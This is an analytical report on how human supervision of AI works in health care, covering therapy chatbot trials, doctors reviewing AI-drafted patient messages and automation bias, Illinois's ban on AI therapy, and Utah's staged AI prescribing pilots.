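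Moving from one stage to the next also takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one reply in 100,000 causes serious harm, a developer would need 300,000 replies with no such harm. At 260 replies per person, the trial would need more than 1,150 users, eleven times as many as Therabot's had.

The main argument against waiting is the shortage of therapists. Michigan Public (2025) cites an estimate of one mental health clinician for every 340 Americans. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *What research actually shows about AI therapy with Dr Nick Jacobson* gives a much lower figure of 35 providers per 100,000 people, even in the best-served areas. The two estimates presumably count different professions. Since about a third of people have a mental disorder in any given year, the lower estimate implies more than 900 potential patients per provider. In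 a 2025 survey reported by Valley News, nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients, and more than a third accepted no health insurance.

For many people, the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is no therapy, or a general chatbot not designed for therapy. Jacobson says that asking a general chatbot to act as a therapist is already the most common way people use AI for their mental health. Requiring full supervision of therapy chatbots could leave these people with a worse option that has no supervision.

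The strength of this argument depends partly on how much time supervision takes. Reading 260 replies at 30 seconds each takes about 2.2 hours. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions. A clinician could therefore supervise perhaps three times as many patients as they could treat. Even so, reading one course of treatment for each of 900 patients would take almost 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year with no time left for therapy. Reviewers with less training could do some of the reading, with clinicians on call for difficult cases.

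The shortage is a good reason to make supervision cheaper, but it doesn't show that an unsupervised chatbot is better than nothing. The Therabot trial compared a supervised chatbot with a waiting list, and Tessa's users might have been better off without a chatbot. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, told Valley News that access to a chatbot at any hour could make people dependent. He deliberately takes calls from patients between sessions only in emergencies.

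Experts remain divided. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* likens a chatbot used without a clinician to an over-the-counter medicine. The comparison is useful but too favorable to chatbots, because a chatbot's replies vary, unlike the contents of a packet of tablets, and many of these products reached the public without rigorous testing.

### Trials with lighter supervision

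Later studies have relied more on software to decide which messages people should review. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults for up to a year as they used a model built for mental health. Automated safeguards screened for signs of danger, and clinicians confirmed that the safeguards had escalated cases appropriately. Some of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, the company that developed the model.

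In the Slingshot study, which had no control group, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79 within ten weeks, although the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as non-responding. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points (about 0.7 times the standard deviation of their changes in score) in eight weeks without any chatbot. The two studies' figures in standard deviations are not calculated in exactly the same way, but much of the improvement in the Slingshot study could have happened without treatment.

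*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026) describes a pilot study with a similar safety system. Eight percent of participants triggered an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none met their criteria for contacting the participant. Reviewing only the alerts is far less work than reading every message, but two hours is a long time in a suicidal crisis, and staff would miss any dangerous message that didn't trigger an alert.

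Jacobson plans a similar change for Therabot. The classifiers detected risk so well in the first trial that later trials will rely on them more, with people still overseeing the system. The classifiers could plausibly find many of the cases behind the 15 safety interventions, because those began with something a user wrote. They are less likely to find cases like the 13 corrections, because a classifier that looks for danger in a user's messages would have nothing to detect when a calm person asks about a medicine and Therabot gives bad advice. To catch such errors, the team would need a second check on Therabot's replies, or people who keep reading a sample of ordinary conversations.

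*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026), which presents an automated monitoring tool, argues that oversight of therapy chatbots should be continuous and independent. Independence matters for Therabot because Jacobson and Heinz now have a financial interest in how much supervision it needs. They have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it to market, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

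In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies. Its developers had hoped for regulatory clearance, but Heinz now doubts that the US Food and Drug Administration will ever approve it, because the agency is used to judging products that don't change.

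## Doctors checking replies drafted by AI

Therabot's staff could often correct a bad reply only after the user had read it. In hospitals that use AI to draft answers to patients' messages, clinicians approve the drafts before patients see them. Hospitals rely on this check every day, and researchers have measured how well it works.

### From a patient's message to a reply

Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their doctors (Hu, Guo and colleagues, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 2025). The number of messages more than doubled during the Covid pandemic and has stayed high. Primary care doctors now get almost 50 a day (Biro and Ratwani, *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*).

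When a patient sends a message, the software passes it to a language model, often with information from the patient's medical record. The model's draft appears below the message. The clinician can edit the draft and send it, or write a new reply. More than 100 health systems use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

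In April 2025, Biro, Ratwani and colleagues published *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, an experiment on whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies in a simulation.

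Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on Covid vaccination. A third did not convey how urgent a possible blood clot was. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors in replies drafted by AI. Only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. Another four to eight edited the draft without fixing the error, so an edited draft has not necessarily been checked. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

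The study included only 20 doctors. If 13 of them missed an error, the share of similar doctors who would miss it could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The researchers also used only one example of each error, so we can't tell from the results which kinds of error doctors miss most often. No patient's health depended on the replies, which may have made the doctors less careful than they are at work. Because all the doctors worked from drafts, we don't know how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

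The test was probably easier than real work in one respect, though, because more than one draft in five was faulty. Biro and Ratwani point out that people monitor a system less carefully as it becomes more reliable. A doctor who has approved 50 good drafts in a row may not be looking for a mistake in the next one.

### How many faulty replies reach patients

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and that doctors work from all of them. If they miss 65% to 75% of the faults, as in the experiment, the number of faulty replies that reach patients is between

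50 × 0.65 ≈ 33

and

50 × 0.75 ≈ 38

The assumed 5% fault rate is reasonable for the models of that time. In a 2024 study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's replies to questions from 100 invented patients. They judged that 7.1% of the replies could harm the patient if sent unedited and that 0.6% could be fatal, most often because GPT-4 had not told the patient to get medical help at once. If doctors missed such faults as often as they did in Biro's experiment, about four potentially fatal replies per 1,000 would reach patients. Everyday messages about prescriptions and appointments are less dangerous than questions from cancer patients, so the rate in general practice should be lower.

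A better model would produce fewer faulty drafts but could also make doctors less attentive. If faults fell from 50 to 10 in 1,000 drafts while the share that doctors miss rose from 70% to 90%, nine faulty replies would go out instead of 35, so patients would be safer. But doctors would have to read all 1,000 drafts to stop one faulty reply, which would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds per draft.

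### Why people follow wrong suggestions

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it, is easier to study in radiology than in replies to patients, because researchers can compare each reading with a known answer. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). For each mammogram, they chose a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

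| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice. Real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and the readings in the experiment had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a bad suggestion from the difficulty of the image. Still, image difficulty alone is very unlikely to explain a 60-percentage-point fall in accuracy among the inexperienced readers.

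Another experiment avoided this problem by showing readers the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results suggest that enough experience can protect readers from false alarms, at least when they can check the marked spot directly.

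People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital might therefore have some of the same trouble if junior staff wrote the drafts.

It may help if reviewers form their own opinion first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, then saw the AI's advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they changed their answer to agree with it only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, about 7% of all assessments. This figure is not directly comparable with the mammogram results because it also counts assessments in which the AI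 was right. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct answers more often, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

When a patient portal shows the doctor a finished answer next to the question, that answer probably influences the doctor's reply. In the study by Mass General Brigham, cancer doctors edited GPT-4's drafts into replies that were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies the doctors had written unaided. The doctors may have kept GPT-4's explanations because the explanations were good, or because they had stopped thinking about what else to say.

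### Fluent prose and missing sentences

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot. Checking a paragraph of medical advice is harder, and Sánchez suggests that it takes much the same reasoning as working out the advice independently. Fluent, confident wording may also make advice seem more certain than it is, though Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

Omissions are particularly hard to notice. The advice about stomach viruses could have been good for a child who had one, so a doctor who checked it sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct. To notice the danger, the doctor had to go back to the message and think of ketoacidosis. Only five of the 20 doctors did so, according to Medical Economics.

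The same thing can happen with images. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among cancers the AI had failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

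Omissions are also common in medical text written by AI. Biro and Ratwani tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. They found 127 errors in 44 notes, and the most frequent kind was omitting something the doctor and patient had discussed. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician's complaint about a well-written AI summary from another hospital. The summary listed the patient's new medicines but didn't explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers, or whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician noticed the gap because the next treatment decisions depended on the missing information. Someone approving the summary at the first hospital, who already knew the reasons, could easily have missed it.

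AI-drafted replies to patients often leave out questions that clinicians ask. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts by three small language models with clinicians' replies. When given only minimal instructions, the models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies, and about medication in 5%, compared with 30%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies.

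Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI's reply suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the doctor's asked whether she could be pregnant. A busy reviewer who saw only the AI's reply might have improved the diet advice and sent it.

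### What the drafts save

Clinicians have been much less willing to use drafts in real hospitals than in Biro's simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health workers in New York used drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. They used only 19.4% of the drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the number of patient messages at more than 55,000.

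The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. The 19.4% presumably refers to the messages that did get one, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, staff used only about one in every 26 drafts. Glancing at each of the roughly 44,000 unneeded drafts for ten seconds would have taken more than 120 hours. The drafts did reduce patients' wait for an answer by 6.76%.

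Low use also reduces the number of faults that reach patients. If 1,000 patients receive a reply and staff start from a draft in 194 cases, about ten of those drafts will be faulty at the 5% rate assumed earlier, and six or seven of them will reach patients. The number will be lower if clinicians are more likely to discard bad drafts than good ones. Discarding a draft is very safe, but it gives up any time the draft might have saved.

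Hu and colleagues list pilots with similar results at other hospitals, where clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the second pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Doctors therefore seem to edit more at work than they did in Biro's simulation, though they may edit a draft without finding its errors.

It is doubtful that the drafts save clinicians time. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, which covered 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health, access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. The doctors still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. Hu and colleagues describe another pilot in which clinicians saved no time but reported less exhaustion from work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging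 through patient portals* found that many clinicians felt less burdened, although measured time savings were inconsistent.

Seegmiller and colleagues tried to measure how much editing a good draft would need. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system, used most of them to train models, and tested the models on smaller sets. A program compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to delete and add. The best models would have reduced this editing by 25% to 26%.

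Dartmouth describes this as a study of a portal that uses AI, but according to the paper, the hospital network had not adopted AI drafts for live messages. The percentage is therefore an estimate from comparing texts, not from timing doctors at work. It also assumes that clinicians would edit every draft until it matched what they would have written. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%. A good reply can differ from a colleague's, so in practice a doctor would probably accept more of the draft and edit less, which would save time but can also let errors through.

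Sarah Preum, who co-wrote the paper, worries that doctors will end up "playing AI janitor". Her co-author Tim Burdick, a family doctor, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors need to change less than 30% of the text.

### Attempts to keep reviewers alert

Training alone has not stopped doctors from being misled by AI errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's normal suggestions for six cases. The other half received suggestions in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six, and they reasoned less accurately. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that the course did not fully protect them from the errors.

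Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a planned trial of a lighter approach, which combines information about the model's general accuracy with a second prompt tied to the individual case. The registry lists the trial as not yet enrolling, so there is no evidence yet that the nudges work.

In comments to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested similar measures, such as showing how probable each of the AI's answers is and making sure users feel accountable for their decisions. Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines. That might well have helped with the typing error, but not with the child with ketoacidosis, because software cannot highlight a warning that isn't in the draft. Showing doctors a short list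 of dangerous conditions to rule out, based on the patient's message, before they see the draft would address omissions better, though the software could leave something off that list too.

Changing the order of work may work better than asking people to concentrate. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that doctors with AI support included the right kidney diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it. Doctors who saw the AI's answer seldom gave up a correct one of their own. The researchers think the fixed format of the suggestions may have encouraged doctors to consider them more deliberately, but they did not test this. In an earlier trial they cite, two collaborative ways of working with AI raised accuracy from 75% to 85% and 82%, respectively. These were diagnostic cases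 that doctors knew were difficult, so the results may not apply to a doctor who has already checked dozens of routine messages that day.

### The critiques by Green and Elish

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that weak oversight can be worse than none. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can then adopt such a system without fixing it or asking whether to use it at all.

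Green later pointed to a practical cause, which is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Spatola makes a related complaint about current American policy, in which keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default answer to worries about AI in government (*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, 2026).

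Green wrote about government decisions, but the argument fits hospitals fairly well. A hospital probably wouldn't let a model send advice directly to patients if it expected 5% of the advice to be faulty. It may accept the same model as a drafting tool because a doctor checks the drafts. If the doctor misses two-thirds of the faults, most of the hospital's confidence in that check is unfounded.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

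When a doctor approves a reply drafted by AI, it goes out under the doctor's name, and the hospital and the software company can both say that a professional approved it. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

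Biro's results make it hard to blame only the individual doctors. If 19 of 20 doctors send at least one faulty reply, doing so is normal and the twentieth doctor is unusually careful. An employer that relies on every doctor being that careful has designed the job badly.

### The case for imperfect review

In the example of 1,000 drafts, even doctors who miss 65% to 75% of the faults stop 12 to 17 faulty replies, any of which might have hurt someone. This is a sound reason to prefer reviewed drafts to unreviewed ones, but it does not justify a hospital in using a model it would otherwise have rejected, which is the decision that worries Green.

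Reviewers can do much better than the doctors in Biro's experiment. *For the record*, a review of AI in medical note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians regularly change names, doses and details of tests in AI-drafted notes. Such notes are easier to check because the clinician remembers the consultation. Speech-recognition errors also often produce a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well.

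The fairest comparison is with doctors who write every reply themselves. If they send more than 38 faulty replies in 1,000, even poorly checked AI drafts would be an improvement, but none of these experiments measured that rate. Doctors do make mistakes without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of American outpatients experience a diagnostic error, though a wrong diagnosis is different from a faulty message.

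Reviewers may also remove good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to use much of the help the model could have provided. As models improve, hospitals will need to count the correct drafts that reviewers make worse as well as the faulty ones they fix.

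*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that few edits can mean an accurate model or an inattentive reviewer, so the amount of editing does not show how accurate the drafts are or how carefully doctors check them. It also describes a comparison between AI and people extracting data on hospital quality, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements.

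A hospital could directly measure the share of faults its reviewers miss by occasionally planting a faulty draft among the real ones, with software that stops it from being sent. A hundred such tests would give that share to within about nine percentage points. They would also give doctors a reason to expect a mistake in the next draft.

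## Supervision set by the state: therapy in Illinois, prescribing in Utah

Hospitals decide how closely their doctors must check AI-drafted replies, but for some other uses of AI in health care, Illinois and Utah have set the rules themselves. Illinois has barred AI from talking to therapy clients since August 2025, even under a therapist's supervision. Utah, by contrast, lets AI prescribe certain medicines and loosens the supervision in stages if the results are good.

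### What Illinois allows in therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (*Public Act 104-0054*) allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy or offer it to the public. They may use AI for some tasks but remain fully responsible for everything it produces.

| What the AI does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, messages about logistics | Allowed |
| Keeping records and therapy notes | Allowed, with written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
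| Analysing anonymised data on clients' progress | A professional must review it |
| Recommendations and treatment plans | A professional must review and approve them |
| Independent therapeutic decisions | Barred |
| Therapeutic communication with clients | Barred even with review |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Barred even with review |

A client who accepts general terms of use has not given valid consent. The act bars AI-made treatment plans only if a professional has not reviewed and approved them, although the Illinois House Democrats (2025) said in June 2025 that therapists could not use AI to make treatment plans.

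The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not require the department to publish what it finds.

### Would a supervised therapy chatbot be legal?

Therabot would almost certainly be illegal in Illinois, even with staff reading every message. The state's act defines therapeutic communication to include reflecting a client's feelings, offering empathy in distress and suggesting therapeutic strategies, which is most of what Therabot does. It bars licensed professionals from letting AI do any of this directly with a client, and it has no exception for clinical trials.

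It is harder to say whether the act permits prior approval, where a therapist reads an AI-drafted message, edits it and sends it, as Koko's volunteers did with GPT-3. The act allows only administrative and supplementary uses of AI, and neither category covers writing therapeutic messages. A therapist could argue that the client is communicating with a person, but a cautious therapist would not risk it. Koko might be exempt, because the act does not apply to peer support from people with lived experience.

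The ban on detecting mental states could make therapy less safe. Suicidal intent is presumably a mental state, so an Illinois therapist probably could not use a suicide-risk classifier like Therabot's even to decide which client to call first. California's new law on companion chatbots, by contrast, requires operators to act when they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide.

### Chatbots that do not claim to be therapists

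The act does not mention general-purpose chatbots. It defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. A Character.AI character that presents itself as a therapist seems to fit this definition. ChatGPT probably doesn't, because OpenAI offers it for almost any purpose, although a user can ask it to act as a therapist and have much the same conversation.

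A company might also avoid the act by calling its product a self-help tool. The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, but it leaves open whether a chatbot counts as "materials".

The law is therefore strictest with the most careful developers. A developer who builds a therapy chatbot and hires clinicians to read every message is breaking the law, but one who offers a general chatbot with no clinicians probably isn't.

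### The case for and against the ban

Representative Barbara Hernandez, who backed the bill, compared AI therapy to a chatbot that imitates a doctor and diagnoses a patient who has serious stomach pain. Hernandez argued that the people responsible for such a chatbot would face serious consequences, and that mental health patients deserve the same protection. This is a strong argument against chatbots that pose as professionals, but a weaker one against a product like Therabot, whose users knew they were talking to software.

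A better argument for banning supervised chatbots too is that supervision often fails. Therabot's staff had to correct 13 replies after the chatbot had sent them, and each planted error in Biro's experiment was missed by most of the doctors. If reviewers are that unreliable, a state may reasonably require a person to do the talking.

The main objection to Illinois's ban is that therapists are in short supply, so a client who loses access to a supervised chatbot may turn to an unsupervised one. The ban also prevents the trials that could show how well supervision works. It is easier to defend for unsupervised products than for research in which clinicians watch every conversation.

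The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. One of its categories is restrictions on professional services such as therapy.

### How Utah suspends a rule

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a 2025 law that limits how these chatbots use personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The office says the law gives companies a defined path to offer them.

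The office can also suspend or adjust a state rule for one company's product if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time. The office can end an agreement at any time and stresses that taking part is not an endorsement.

Utah's first agreement for AI prescribing was with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The patient answers questions about their medical history, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. The pilot covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions when it began in January 2026, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and patients paid $4 per renewal.

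In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal. In the next, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and doctors check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The original agreement allowed this change after 250 renewals in total. With 192 drugs, that averaged 1.3 per drug, so doctors might never have checked a renewal for some drugs. The office now requires 250 renewals in each group of medicines and has removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

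### What the renewal results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives 97%, but that figure includes every case in which at least one of two physicians agreed.

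The two percentages are compatible if the 91% counts individual reviews. For 100 recommended renewals with two reviews each, physicians disagreed with the software in 18 of the 200 reviews (9%). Neither physician agreed in three cases, which accounts for six of those disagreements. The other 12 must come from 12 cases in which only one physician approved. Both physicians therefore agreed with the software in 85 cases.

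By this calculation, the two physicians reached the same verdict in 88 of 100 cases, about as often as they agreed with the software. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, in which the office told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The result is respectable, although neither physician supported about three in every 100 recommended renewals.

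Physicians also judged the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on, or about 9% of all requests (0.28 × 0.31). These mistakes take up time but are much safer than a wrong renewal.

The agreement rates warrant caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has therefore started an independent evaluation. If the physicians saw the software's recommendation before deciding, automation bias would also have increased agreement. The state could avoid this by having physicians judge each case before showing them the recommendation.

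About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but a practitioner had to authorise every request at that stage, so the result reflects the work of both the software and the practitioners. An outside test had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

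### Acne prescriptions from a short list

In October 2026 Utah went further and let AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. A patient verifies their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

The software may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe tablets. It must refuse or refer certain patients, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state calls these rules hard stops.

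ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out how the supervision loosens.

| Stage | Patients | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

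Nolla can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state. It must also meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This matters because the software may not keep performing as it did in the first 100 cases. If Nolla replaced the underlying model, for example, those cases would be much weaker evidence of how the new version performs.

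### Are 100 or 500 clean cases enough?

By the rule of three, 100 cases without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3%. With 500 such cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. This table gives the chance that software with a given rate of serious errors would complete each test without making one.

| True rate of serious errors | Clean run of 100 | Clean run of 500 | Errors per 100,000 patients |
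|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 10 |

A test of 500 cases is too weak for any product whose mistakes can kill. It would nearly always detect software that made a serious error once in every 100 prescriptions, but would usually miss a rate of one in 1,000.

In the first stage, the state should also count the prescriptions that the two physicians reject. If they reject a dangerous prescription, no patient suffers an adverse event, so "no serious adverse events" would be true even though the software had failed. The agreement target counts these rejections indirectly, but it allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and with that result the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

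Two independent reviewers would catch more faults than one. If each missed 70% of the faults, roughly as in Biro's experiment, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 49%. In practice they would probably miss more, because both would tend to miss the same faults.

In the third stage, sampling will be slow to find rare errors. Suppose the app issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. A 10% sample would take five months on average to include the first error, and by then about ten patients would have been affected. Reports of side effects should reveal some of these cases sooner, but only if the patient connects the problem with the treatment.

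### What the short list adds

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the software's estimated failure rate, and the list of approved drugs limits the harm a failure can do. Isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, and Nolla's software cannot prescribe it as long as ordinary program code enforces the list. A 0.6% chance of a rash that clears up when the patient stops using a cream may be acceptable, but a 0.6% chance that a therapy chatbot will encourage a suicidal person would not be. No list of approved outputs could prevent that without ending free conversation.

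After-the-fact review also suits acne treatment better than it suits most medical advice. If a physician finds a poor choice of cream a week later, the app can usually tell the patient to stop using it before it does much harm.

The list does not help the software detect what is missing. If a mark on the face is not acne, every drug on the list is wrong and the patient needs a referral. The draft about stomach viruses in Biro's experiment failed in the same way. The hard stops also depend largely on what patients know and report, so a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant could get past them.

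The renewal pilots also limit the software's choices, but their medicines carry more varied risks. Their lists range from about 20 drugs to about 200, and one pilot renews psychiatric medicines. Wrongly renewing a heart drug can do much more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream, so 250 clean cases may be plenty for some medicines and far too few for others. The required number should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

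### Utah's critics

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April objecting to the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned about only after the state agreed to it. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they wanted the programme halted because automatic renewals could miss side effects and drug interactions. The state replied the next day and defended its vetting and safeguards in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposed pilots with the office.

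Some objections concern information the software doesn't have. Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, while a pharmacist can. Having physicians review more of the software's decisions would not help, because they don't have a reading either.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. Bressman and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of training and tests. They also question whether Doctronic needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought it.

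Every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, even if no physician sees it beforehand. That physician could be blamed for errors they had little control over, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Utah has partly guarded against this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service, and companies in the pilots must carry insurance for AI errors or insure themselves.

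Supporters of Utah's pilots argue mainly that they improve access and produce evidence. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month and requires no appointment, while a dermatologist may be expensive and have a long waiting list. The office says the pilots exist to gather evidence about whether a rule should change, which Illinois's ban does not do. But the quality of that evidence depends on whether the state can check what companies report, and the office has already asked the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals.

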